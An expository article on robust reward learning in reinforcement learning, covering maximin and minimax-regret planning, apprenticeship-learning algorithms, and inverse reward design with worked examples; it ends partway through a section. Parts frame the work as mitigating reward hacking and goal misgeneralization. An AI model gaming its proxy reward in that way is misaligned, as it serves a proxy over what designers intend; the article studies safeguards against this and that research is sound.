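# Planning for the worst plausible reward function in apprenticeship learning and inverse reward design

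## Unknown reward functions and the worst-case rule

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a robot or a program) tries to earn as much reward as possible, and a reward function states how much each situation is worth. This function is hard to write. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, pedestrian safety, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and many other factors. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, neither believed they could write down how much weight each factor should get.

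An agent with the wrong reward function can score well on it and still do damage, so some researchers have the agent consider every reward function that the designers might plausibly intend. Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the behavior whose lowest score across those functions is as high as possible. The rule is still in use. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train agents against the worst reward function that keeps a given correlation with the one the designers supplied.

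### What a policy is worth

The usual model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. Rewards are usually multiplied by a discount factor γ, below 1, for each step of delay, and the value of a policy is the average total discounted reward it earns.

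Designers rarely assign a reward to each state separately. Instead, they choose features, which are measured properties of a state such as whether the car has just hit something or which lane it is in, and give each one a weight. Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s and w for the list of weights. The reward is then linear in the features, R(s) = w · φ(s), meaning that each feature value is multiplied by its weight and the results are summed. A feature can itself be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state, as Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) point out in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, so the linear form is less restrictive than it looks. The main assumption is that the list of features includes what matters.

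Abbeel and Ng's derivation of a policy's value takes one line:

$$V(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)\Big] = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be factored out of the average. This leaves a vector, μ(π), with one entry per feature, which is the discounted total of that feature that the policy collects on average. Researchers call these totals feature expectations. They depend on the policy and the environment but not on the weights, so a program can compute μ(π) without knowing the true weights, then calculate the policy's value under any candidate w as the dot product of w and μ(π).

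### Evidence about the weights

The agent needs evidence to narrow down w. In apprenticeship learning, the evidence is an expert's behavior. The agent watches the expert do the task and tries to do about as well, or better, under a reward function it never sees. In inverse reward design, the evidence is a reward function that the designer wrote. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats this proxy reward as an observation about the intended reward. The designer wrote it with certain training environments in mind, so it is informative about those environments but may be unreliable for kinds of terrain they did not contain.

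Neither kind of evidence usually determines the weights exactly, and papers describe the remaining possibilities in two ways. One is a plausible set W, without probabilities. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows how evidence constrains such a set. If the expert behaves optimally, W contains only the reward functions under which no policy earns more than the expert's. If a person prefers one trajectory to another, W contains only those that give the preferred trajectory at least as much total reward. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) relaxes the optimality condition to include any weights under which the expert comes within a margin ε of the best possible performance. Liu and colleagues define the set by correlation with the proxy reward, measured on the states and actions that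 a reference policy visits.

The other description is a posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions given the evidence. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) motivate it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a small MDP in which three quite different reward functions, each with its high reward in a different state, all explain the expert's behavior. They start from a prior, assume that the expert is more likely to take more valuable actions, and apply Bayes' rule. The posterior seldom has a simple formula, so programs mostly work with samples from it. For years the computation required limited the approach to small problems, but Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) learn an approximate posterior from raw pixels in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

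Maximizing expected value, the obvious way to plan with a posterior, discards most of what the posterior contains. By the same linearity as before, the average of w · μ(π) over the posterior equals the average w times μ(π), so the policy that does best on average is the optimal policy for the average reward function. Ramachandran and Amir proved this without assuming features, since the value of a fixed policy is always linear in the rewards of the states. The result does assume that the agent learns nothing more about the reward along the way. This planner treats a terrain with a certain penalty of 1.5 points the same as one that is probably harmless but might carry a penalty of 20, if their averages are equal.

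### The rule and its reference point

The maximin policy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w \in W}\ w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

The worst-case rule evaluates each policy under the weights in W that give it the lowest value, then selects the policy for which that lowest value is highest. With a posterior, W is typically a batch of samples. Lazzati and Metelli justify the rule by the lack of a better option, because they know only that the intended reward is in the set and have no distribution for averaging over it.

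The rule guarantees that if W contains the intended reward, the agent earns at least its worst-case value. But W may not contain the intended reward, and even if it does, the guaranteed value may be too low to be useful. When the value is too low, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more evidence or accepting a weaker guarantee. Liu and colleagues note that their correlation condition doesn't constrain states and actions the reference policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low. Someone has to set a limit on how low it can be, or the agent will avoid all of those states and actions.

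Maximin policies are often random, even though randomness never helps when the reward is known. Suppose one road is worth 10 under one plausible reward and 0 under another, and a second road is worth the reverse. Each road has a worst case of 0. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin gets the average of the two roads' feature expectations, so its expected value is 5 under either reward.

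The formula above is the absolute version. The relative version subtracts a reference point before taking the worst case:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w \in W}\ w \cdot \big(\mu(\pi) - \mu_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Syed and Schapire's 2007 paper, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, uses the expert's feature expectations as the reference in a game where an opponent picks the reward. When there is no expert, it sets the reference to zero, which gives the absolute version of the worst-case rule.

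Absolute and relative maximin can lead to different choices, as an example from Huang and colleagues shows. An expert takes the top route, which is worth 100 under one plausible reward and 70 under the other. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. Absolute maximin picks the bottom route because its worst case is 90, compared with 70 for the top. Relative maximin picks the top route because copying the expert loses nothing relative to the expert, while the bottom route loses 10 under the first reward. That choice is prudent if the aim is never to do worse than the expert, but timid if the aim is a high guaranteed score.

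There is always a reference point, even if it is only an arbitrary zero. Using μ_ref as the reference subtracts w · μ_ref from every policy's value. For any one w, this amount is the same for every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best for that w or which is best on average. But the amount varies with w, so it can change which w counts as the worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this by saying that rewards are relative rather than absolute.

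A policy's regret under a reward function is how much lower its value is than that of the best policy for that function. Under minimax regret, the planner chooses the policy whose largest regret over the plausible reward functions is smallest.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer this criterion to maximin, which they find too conservative. They reason that regret penalizes a policy under a reward function only if another policy would have done better under it. A reward function under which every policy does badly therefore has no extra influence on which policy is chosen.

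### Two routes

A robot can reach its goal by a long route of four steps or by a shortcut of two steps that crosses a terrain its designers never considered. Each step costs 1 point, and the terrain is worth an unknown amount t. Leaving out discounting, the feature expectations (steps, crossings) are (4, 0) for the long route and (2, 1) for the shortcut, and the weights are (−1, t). The long route is therefore worth −4 under every reward and the shortcut −2 + t. Here are two sets of beliefs about t:

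| Case | Terrain worth | Chance | Long route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | +1 | 0.5 | −4 | −1 |
| One | 0 | 0.4 | −4 | −2 |
| One | −20 | 0.1 | −4 | −22 |
| Two | +20 | 0.9 | −4 | +18 |
| Two | −3 | 0.1 | −4 | −5 |

In case one, the terrain is worth −1.5 on average, which makes the shortcut worth −3.5, and the expected-reward planner takes it. A maximin planner takes the long route because its worst case is −4, compared with −22 for the shortcut. A minimax-regret planner also takes the long route, which can fall at most 3 points short of the better choice, while the shortcut can fall 18 points short.

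Maximin is attractive in cases like this, but this case also shows a weakness of working from samples. Ten independent draws from these beliefs miss the −20 about 35 percent of the time. When that happens, a planner that takes the minimum over the samples drives onto the terrain with no indication of the risk.

In case two the shortcut is worth 15.7 on average and the expected-reward planner takes it without difficulty. Maximin still refuses, because −5 is lower than −4. The 90 percent chance of a large gain has no influence on the decision, and would have none if it were 99.9 percent. Minimax regret accepts: the shortcut can lose 1 point against the better choice, the long route 22. (If the robot may randomize, the exact minimax-regret policy takes the shortcut 22 times in 23 here, and one time in seven in case one.)

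Maximin fails in case two because it judges policies only by the reward function under which no policy can earn much. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) report a similar failure in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their setting, the uncertainty is about the environment rather than the reward, and training for the best worst-case value can leave an agent pursuing the wrong goal when some situations offer low returns whatever the agent does.

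The reference point also matters in this example. Measuring both routes against the long route changes nothing. If they are measured against the shortcut, the shortcut scores 0 under every reward, while the long route in case one scores −3, −2 or +18. The long route's worst score is now −3, so maximin sends the robot across terrain with a one-in-ten chance of being worth −20. The rule is cautious about departures from the reference point, which protects against danger only if the reference point is safe.

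### What would count as evidence that caution helps

In case one, refusing the shortcut saves 18 points in one run out of ten, an average of 1.8 points per run, but gives up 2 or 3 points in each of the other nine, an average of 2.3 per run. In case two, it saves an average of 0.1 points per run and gives up 19.8. Refusing the shortcut lowers the average score in both cases, as it must, because no policy can beat the expected-reward planner on average when the probabilities are right.

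So the case for maximin must rest on something else. A loss of 20 may understate the harm, because the robot does not survive it, or the probabilities may be wrong. In case one, a small error in the probabilities is enough to make the shortcut worse even on average, since the chance of −20 need only be above roughly one in eight instead of one in ten. In case two, the chance of the bad outcome would have to exceed 95 percent, so distrust of the probabilities is a poor reason to refuse the risk.

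An experiment on caution therefore needs to measure both the harm avoided and the task reward given up, judged by the intended reward. Tests run only on dangerous terrain measure just the harm avoided, so a robot that never moves would get a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that risk-averse planning steers a robot away from unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. The lost reward shows up only in tests where the unfamiliar thing is sometimes harmless or valuable. Brown and colleagues report both sides by giving each policy's average return and its conditional value at risk, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

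If a worst-case planner outperforms an agent that follows the proxy reward literally, the improvement may come only from accounting for uncertainty about the reward. To test whether the worst-case rule itself helps, a researcher has to compare it with a planner that has the same posterior over rewards but maximizes the average reward.

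## The driving simulator: apprenticeship learning as a game against the reward

In 2007, Syed and Schapire tested the worst-case rule in a simple highway driving simulator. They wanted an alternative to Abbeel and Ng's method, which matches the expert's feature expectations and therefore performs close to the expert's level, even when the expert does poorly.

### Matching the expert

A policy's value is w · μ(π), so a learner whose feature expectations are close to the expert's earns about what the expert earns, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng assume that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. If the straight-line distance between the learner's feature expectations and the expert's is at most ε, then

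$$|V(\pi) - V(\pi_E)| = |w \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu_E)| \le \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

Their projection method finds such a policy in rounds. It starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats these steps:

1. Subtract the learner's current feature expectations from the expert's and use the result as the weights. Features the learner collects too little of get positive weights, and features it collects too much of get negative ones.
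2. Find the best policy for that reward and compute its feature expectations.
3. Draw a line from the learner's current feature expectations to those of the new policy, and move to the point on it closest to the expert's.
4. Stop if that point is within ε of the expert's feature expectations.

Each point reached this way corresponds to a mixed policy, in which the learner picks one of the policies found so far at random, with fixed probabilities, and follows it from start to finish. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows as k ln k, where k is the number of features.

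The inequality limits the difference in both directions, as Abbeel and Ng's driving tests illustrate. One of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that hit as many cars as possible. They ran the algorithm for 30 rounds per style and picked a policy by inspection. The nasty demonstrator was in collision 11.7 percent of the time and the learned policy 13.3 percent. The reward behind that policy gave collisions a weight of +0.23, compared with −0.08 for the nice style. Imitating the collisions is right if the demonstrator's behavior is the only evidence about what the designers want, but bad if the designers already know that collisions are undesirable.

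### Beating the expert in the worst case

Syed and Schapire give up on matching. Their learner tries to beat the expert by as much as possible under the weights that are least favorable to it. They require the weights to be nonnegative and to sum to 1, and they let features range from −1 to 1. The quantity of interest is

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ \big[\,w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu_E\,\big]$$

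where ψ is a mixed policy. This is relative maximin with the expert as the reference point. The game against the opponent who picks the weights is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses, and v* is the value of the game.

Call μ_i(ψ) − μ_{E,i} the learner's lead on feature i, which is negative if the learner trails. For given weights, the payoff is a weighted average of the leads. An average cannot be lower than its smallest item, so the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead is smallest:

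$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\ \min_{i}\ \big[\,\mu_i(\psi) - \mu_{E,i}\,\big]$$

Playing the game would be pointless if v* could be negative, because the learner might then end up worse than the expert. Syed and Schapire rule this out with von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which the value of such a game is the same whichever player moves first. Suppose the opponent has to fix the weights first. The learner then faces an ordinary planning problem with a known reward and can choose the best policy for it, which earns at least as much as the expert. So v* ≥ 0. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, get there faster: the learner can always copy the expert, and then every lead is zero. (The 2007 proof takes the longer way because its learner mixes only deterministic policies, while the expert may act randomly at each step.)

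The game's value, v*, is positive exactly when some policy beats the expert on every feature. If the expert is as good as possible on even one feature, v* is zero, however badly the expert does on the rest.

### The MWAL algorithm

A small game can be solved by listing every strategy, but the learner here has far too many. A 16-by-16 grid with four actions already has 4²⁵⁶ deterministic policies. Syed and Schapire therefore adapt an older method for large games, multiplicative weights, and call the result MWAL (Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning). It runs for a number of rounds T, chosen in advance:

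1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging the discounted feature totals over recorded trajectories. Give every feature a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Find the best policy for the reward with those weights.
4. Compute that policy's feature expectations.
5. Multiply each feature's weight by β raised to the power g_i, where

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{2 \ln k / T}}, \qquad g_i = \frac{(1-\gamma)(\mu_i - \hat\mu_{E,i}) + 2}{4}$$

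6. Go back to step 2. After T rounds, return the mixed policy that picks each round's policy with probability 1/T.

The formula for g_i rescales the learner's lead to lie between 0 and 1. Since β is below 1, features on which the learner leads most lose weight fastest, so the next round's planning problem puts more emphasis on features where it trails. The shift is gradual. With three features and 100 rounds, β is about 0.87, and a feature on which the learner trails by 0.25 per step gains about 1.7 percent in weight per round relative to one on which it leads by 0.25.

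Syed and Schapire prove that, with enough rounds and enough demonstrations, the final policy satisfies

$$V(\psi) \ge V(\pi_E) + v^* - \varepsilon$$

with high probability. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's bound, this one has no upper limit. The rounds needed are

$$T \ge \frac{9 \ln k}{2\,(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}, \qquad \varepsilon' = \frac{1}{3}\Big(\varepsilon - 2\varepsilon_F - \varepsilon_P - 2\varepsilon_H - \frac{2\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

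The number of rounds grows as ln k, where k is the number of features, compared with k ln k for the projection method. For 1,000 features, these factors are about 7 and 6,900, before constants. The constants are large, so even with three features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and no other errors, the formula gives about 4,450 rounds.

The other terms are sources of error. ε_F comes from computing feature expectations approximately, ε_P from planning approximately, and ε_H from cutting the recorded trajectories short. More computation or longer recordings can reduce these three. The representation error ε_R measures how badly the features describe the intended reward. It is the largest difference in any state between the intended reward and w · φ(s), using the weights w that fit best. An error of that size at every step adds up to ε_R/(1 − γ) in the learner's value and the same amount in the expert's. With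 γ = 0.9, a representation error of 0.1 can therefore loosen the guarantee by 2 points, and running more rounds doesn't reduce this loss.

Representation error arises if the intended reward is not linear in the features, or if it depends on something no feature measures. The opponent can put weight only on the features it is given, so if none of them registers pedestrians, the worst case includes no penalty for hitting one. A feature with the wrong sign also produces this error, because the best-fitting weights have to be nonnegative.

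MWAL also needs a model of how actions change the state. When no model is available, Syed and Schapire sketch a way to estimate one from the expert's trajectories, with the pessimistic assumption that any action the expert rarely took in a given state leads to a dead end.

### The driving test

The simulator has a three-lane highway with randomly generated traffic. Syed and Schapire define three features:

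- The collision feature is 0 while the car touches another car and 1/2 otherwise.
- The off-road feature is 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise.
- The speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for slow, medium and fast.

Since the weights are nonnegative, this coding specifies for the learner that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad, but not how important each is relative to the others.

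The learner watched two experts. The fast expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The bad expert drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and went off the road. Another run had no expert, so the reference point was zero.

| Expert | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
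| Fast | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method reproduces both experts. MWAL has half as many collisions as the fast expert, and it ignores the bad expert, ending up with the same figures as in the run without an expert. *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (Syed, 2010) explains that MWAL, when learning from the fast expert, doesn't slow down to avoid the remaining collisions because the intended reward might depend only on speed, in which case any slower policy would do worse than the expert.

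The published table gives one figure per cell and doesn't report the number of runs or any measure of spread. It also has no intended reward for judging the policies. Still, fewer collisions at the same speed is an improvement under any weights the setup allows.

### How much of this the worst case explains

The worst-case rule explains less of the careful driving in these results than one might expect. The feature definitions are simple enough to show this by working out the worst cases by hand.

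Without an expert, the worst case is the smallest of the three feature totals. The speed feature is at least 1/2 at every step and the two safety features are never above 1/2, so the speed total is never smaller than either safety total. Any policy that never touches another car or leaves the road maximizes the smallest total, at 0.5/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 this is 5, whether the car drives slowly or at medium speed.

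Syed and Schapire describe the learned policy as driving as fast as possible without risking a collision, and call it the best policy for the worst case. Driving slowly without collisions is equally good in the worst case, so the learned policy is only one of the best. Syed points out that if the car went any faster, it could not be sure of avoiding every other car, and the opponent could put all the weight on collisions. This explains why the car doesn't go faster than medium speed, but the rule gives no reason for it not to go slower.

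No policy can beat the fast expert on speed, so the learner's lead on that feature, and therefore v*, is at most zero. Since v* is never negative, it must be zero. The guarantee is then only that the learner will do at most ε worse than the expert. The expert's own policy satisfies this, and so does the projection method's copy of it, with 1.1 collisions per second. So the maximin objective doesn't require the drop to 0.5 collisions per second.

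The bad expert is the only case of the three where the objective explains most of the learner's behavior. This expert does badly on every feature, so v* is positive, and any policy that achieves it must collide less, spend less time off the road and drive faster than the expert. Suppose that the simulator runs at ten steps per second, like Abbeel and Ng's, and that the table counts steps in contact with another car. The expert is then in contact 22 percent of the time, and a learner that never collides beats it by about 0.11 per step on the collision feature, which is the largest lead possible there. To get the same lead on speed, the car has to drive at medium speed a little under half the time. So even here the objective doesn't require medium speed throughout.

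The algorithm itself probably breaks the ties between policies. MWAL multiplies positive weights by positive numbers, so no weight ever reaches zero. In every round, a planner that solves its problem exactly will therefore add speed if this doesn't reduce safety, and avoid a collision if this doesn't reduce speed. A lexicographic maximin policy makes the smallest total as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Syed proves that multiplicative weights converges to such a policy if all of the resulting totals (or leads, when there is an expert) are different, but can fail to do so in general. The driving runs don't meet this condition, so the theory makes their behavior unsurprising but doesn't guarantee it. Without an expert, both safety totals end at 5, and with the fast expert, the best possible leads on speed and on staying on the road are both zero.

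The rule's caution also depends on the units. Suppose Syed and Schapire had coded the two safety features as 0 and 1 instead of 0 and 1/2. The same rewards would remain possible, apart from their overall scale. But with γ = 0.9, a careful medium-speed driver would have safety totals of 10 and a speed total of 7.5, for a worst case of 7.5. A fast driver with 0.5 collisions per second, or contact in about 5 percent of steps, would have a worst case of about 9.5, so the rule would prefer the driver who crashes. Syed's lexicographic policies are robust to changes of units that rescale the lowest, tied features equally and leave the others above them. They aren't robust to this change, because it lifts the safety totals above the speed total.

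### The missing comparison

The test compares MWAL with imitation, not with a planner that averages over the possible rewards, but we can estimate what that planner would do. If it treats all allowed weights as equally likely, each feature's average weight is 1/3. Going from medium to fast gains 1/4 on the speed feature at every step, and contact with another car loses 1/2 on the collision feature. At 0.5 collisions per second, again counting ten steps per second, fast driving averages a reward of about 0.66 per step and collision-free driving at medium speed about 0.58, so the averaging planner would drive fast and hit cars.

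So in the no-expert run, worst-case planning and averaging should lead to different behavior, with worst-case planning the safer of the two. Whether it's also better depends on the intended reward. Medium speed scores higher only if the collision weight is more than ten times the speed weight, which happens one time in eleven when weights are drawn evenly. Most people would put the ratio much higher than ten, which is a reason not to treat all weights as equally likely. A planner with a more sensible distribution might well have avoided the collisions without a worst-case rule.

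### What the signs of the features contribute

MWAL improves on a bad expert because its designers specify which features are good. When a feature's sign is unknown, Syed and Schapire suggest including both the feature and its negative, which in effect lets the original weight be positive or negative. They note that doing this for every feature forces v* to zero and makes the learner mimic the expert.

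Syed proves a version for individual features. Suppose the list contains both speed and negative speed. If the learner collects more speed than the expert, it trails on negative speed by the same amount, and if it collects less, it trails on speed. A maximin policy never allows a negative lead, because it could get zero by copying the expert, so the learner has to match the expert's speed exactly. One such pair is enough to make v* zero, although the learner may still beat the expert on features whose signs it knows.

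If the designers leave open whether collisions are good or bad, the maximin policy has to match the bad expert's discounted total of collisions. The learner therefore copies the behavior that a cautious designer would most want it to avoid.

Syed describes two extremes. If there is a single feature of known sign, the learner knows the reward up to scale and can ignore the expert. If every state has its own feature, each accompanied by its negative, any reward function is possible and the learner can only imitate the expert. In the driving test, the improvement over the expert comes from prior knowledge that the designers put into the features, and the demonstrations contribute little. With the bad expert, they make no visible difference, since MWAL's reported speed and collision figures are the same without them.

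Without an expert, unknown signs cause a different problem. If every feature appears with its negative, a policy's worst case is minus its largest feature total in absolute value, so the best policy keeps that largest total as close to zero as possible. In the driving simulator, speed always has the largest total, so the rule favors the lowest speed and is indifferent to collisions. A lexicographic tie-break would make matters worse, because it would next try to bring the safety totals down to zero by keeping the car off the road and in contact with other cars.

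Zero has this effect only because of how Syed and Schapire coded collisions. If the feature were 0 without contact and −1/2 with it, staying near zero would mean avoiding collisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also had to choose a reference point in their gridworld experiments.

### The linear-programming version

MWAL solves a full planning problem in every round and returns a mixture of all the resulting policies. These policies may be very different from one another, which makes the learner's behavior hard to describe. Syed and colleagues avoid both drawbacks with LPAL (Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning), which solves the game with a single linear program.

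LPAL works with visit counts instead of policies. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the learner takes action a in state s. Feature totals are linear in these counts. So are the conditions that make the counts possible: discounted visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted arrivals from other states and from the state itself. The whole problem is then a linear program:

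$$\max_{B,\,x}\ B \quad \text{such that} \quad B \le \sum_{s,a} \phi_i(s)\,x(s,a) - \hat\mu_{E,i} \ \text{ for every feature } i$$

with x nonnegative and satisfying the visit conditions. B is the learner's smallest lead, so maximizing it gives v*, up to the error in estimating the expert's totals. To recover a policy, LPAL divides x(s, a) by the total visits to s, which gives the probability of each action in that state. The result is a single policy with the same guarantee as MWAL's mixture.

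LPAL is also much faster than MWAL. Syed and colleagues timed how long each algorithm took to find a policy worth 95 percent of the expert's. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 features, LPAL took 11 seconds, while MWAL took 2,321 with one standard planner and 1,402 with another. On a 256-by-256 grid with 64 features, LPAL took 589 seconds, while MWAL took 1,874 and 1,470 with the same two planners.

They then went back to the highway with three new experts, each as good as possible on one feature and mediocre on the others. They drew 10,000 sets of weights at random and averaged the value of each policy:

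| Expert is best at | Expert | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

The sizes of these numbers are puzzling. With γ = 0.9, the speed total is at most 10 and the others are at most 5, so weights that sum to 1 and are spread evenly over the features cannot give an average above 6.7. The weights in this test presumably had a different scale, so the ranking is more informative than the exact differences.

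The ranking is what one would expect if tie-breaking drives the results. Each expert is unbeatable on one feature, so v* is zero in all three cases and the guarantee promises no improvement. Both algorithms improve on the experts anyway, and MWAL does so by more. Syed and colleagues suggest that LPAL breaks ties badly when several policies are better than the expert's. A linear-programming solver can stop at any solution with the best worst case, whereas MWAL keeps some weight on every feature. Syed also thinks that lexicographic optimality may account for the difference, but calls this speculation. In any case, two algorithms with the same worst-case objective and the same guarantee produced clearly different driving, so the objective alone cannot explain how good either one was. (Brown and colleagues later compared their Bayesian method with LPAL.)

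### Adversarial rewards as a way to imitate

Later researchers mostly used this kind of game for imitation. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) describes the projection method as minimizing the squared distance between the learner's behavior and the expert's, and MWAL as minimizing the largest single gap between them. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) treats both as ways of solving the same min-max game, and extends the set of possible rewards to neural networks.

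Describing MWAL as "feature matching" is exact only if every feature appears with its negative. The opponent can then penalize a gap in either direction, so the learner has to close it. When the signs of the reward weights are known, the opponent gains nothing from a feature on which the learner is ahead of the expert. MWAL then minimizes the largest shortfall instead of the largest gap, which kept the car from copying the bad expert.

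Zahavy and colleagues fit a popular imitation method, GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), into the same framework. GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behavior from the expert's, and rewards the learner for behavior that the classifier labels as the expert's. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* similarly interprets the reward function in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as a classifier that separates the expert from the policies found so far. In this interpretation, the learner then looks for a policy that passes as the expert's. If the opponent can choose from a rich enough set of rewards, it can penalize any departure from the expert, even one that every designer would welcome.

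Some recent work still restricts the set of possible rewards. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) tests the assumption that the true cost is a weighted average of known costs, with nonnegative weights summing to 1 as in MWAL. In its inventory problem, the known costs are for ordering, holding and sales. The restriction made the weights converge faster. A less restricted method performed about as well in small problems and better as the problems grew. The expert was always optimal, so this comparison cannot show whether the restriction still protects a learner from a bad expert.

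Other methods aim to stay close to the expert under any reward in the class. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) measures the largest gap between the expert's performance and the learner's under any allowed reward. Minimizing this gap is Syed and Schapire's objective with the sign reversed and a more general set of rewards. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) adds penalties on extreme rewards and on the policy's distance from a reference policy. It proves that, for fixed penalty strengths, a regularized version of the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice episodes and N the number of expert trajectories.

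These results concern how reliably a learner can reach the expert's level, which is a practical problem because adversarial training has a reputation for being unstable. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) tries to fix this instability by learning the rule that turns a comparison of expert and learner behavior into a reward. It evaluates the outcome by how far the learner's behavior is from the expert's demonstrations, so a car that avoided the bad expert's collisions would score worse than one that reproduced them.

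## Inverse reward design: a written reward treated as evidence

MWAL's designers specified only which features were good, but designers often write out a whole reward function. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer named Alice expects her robot to cross lawns and dirt paths. She writes a reward that makes it hurry to a target and stay off the grass where possible. The robot then comes to lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that maximizes the reward literally may drive into it.

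Alice presumably chose her reward for the behavior it produced on grass and dirt, so inverse reward design treats it as good evidence about those terrains and almost no evidence about lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red infers that some aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

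### The reward design problem and its inverse

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the definition of a reward design problem from Singh, Lewis and Barto. It has four parts:

- the intended reward r*
- a world model M, which is an MDP without a reward and represents the environment the designer has in mind
- the set of proxy rewards the designer could write
- an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory when the robot plans with a given proxy in M

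The designer's job is to pick the proxy whose resulting behavior in M scores highest under the intended reward. Singh and colleagues were interested in agents with limited abilities, which sometimes do better with a reward other than the intended one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that the designer has limited abilities.

In the inverse problem, the robot has to infer r* from the proxy the designer chose and everything else on the list.

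### From a proxy to a posterior

Write w̃ for the proxy's weights and μ(w̃) for the feature expectations of a robot that plans with them in the training environment. (This model counts features over a fixed number of steps, without discounting.) If the intended weights are w, that behavior is really worth w · μ(w̃). A perfect designer would always choose the proxy for which this value is highest. The model assumes a designer who is only more likely to choose good proxies:

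$$P(\tilde w \mid w, M) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \mu(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tilde w'} \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \mu(\tilde w')\big)$$

At β = 0 the designer picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best proxy. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models many kinds of human feedback with the same exponential form. In each case a person chooses among options that stand for behaviors, and is more likely to choose an option whose behavior is better. In inverse reward design, the options are the rewards Alice could have written.

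Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over the intended weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \mu(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w)}\; P(w)$$

The proxy's weights enter this formula only through μ(w̃), so two proxies that produce the same training behavior lead to the same posterior, even if their weights differ.

The normalizing constant Z(w) sums over every proxy the designer could have written, so it measures how good the alternatives were. A training value of −4 is evidence for w if most other proxies would have done worse under w, and evidence against it if they would have done better.

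### Grass, dirt and lava

Suppose the training environment has no lava and offers two routes, a long one over four dirt cells and a shortcut over two grass cells. Each dirt cell gives a reward of −1. The grass weight is either −1 or −3, with equal probability. The lava weight is independent of the grass weight and, as in case one, is +1, 0 or −20 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

The designer can write any of six proxy rewards, one for each combination of grass and lava weights, and the robot takes the best route under the one she writes. It takes the shortcut under the three proxies with grass at −1 and the long route under the three with grass at −3. In this example, β is 1. The designer writes −3 for grass and 0 for lava, so the robot takes the long route.

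| Intended grass weight | Long route | Shortcut | exp(w · μ(w̃)) | Z(w) | Chance of this proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −4 | −6 | 0.018 | 0.062 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| −1 | −4 | −2 | 0.018 | 0.461 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The long route is worth −4 under both grass weights, so the numerator is the same and all the evidence comes from Z(w). If the grass penalty were only 1 point, half the available proxies would have produced a better route, and the designer probably would have chosen one of them.

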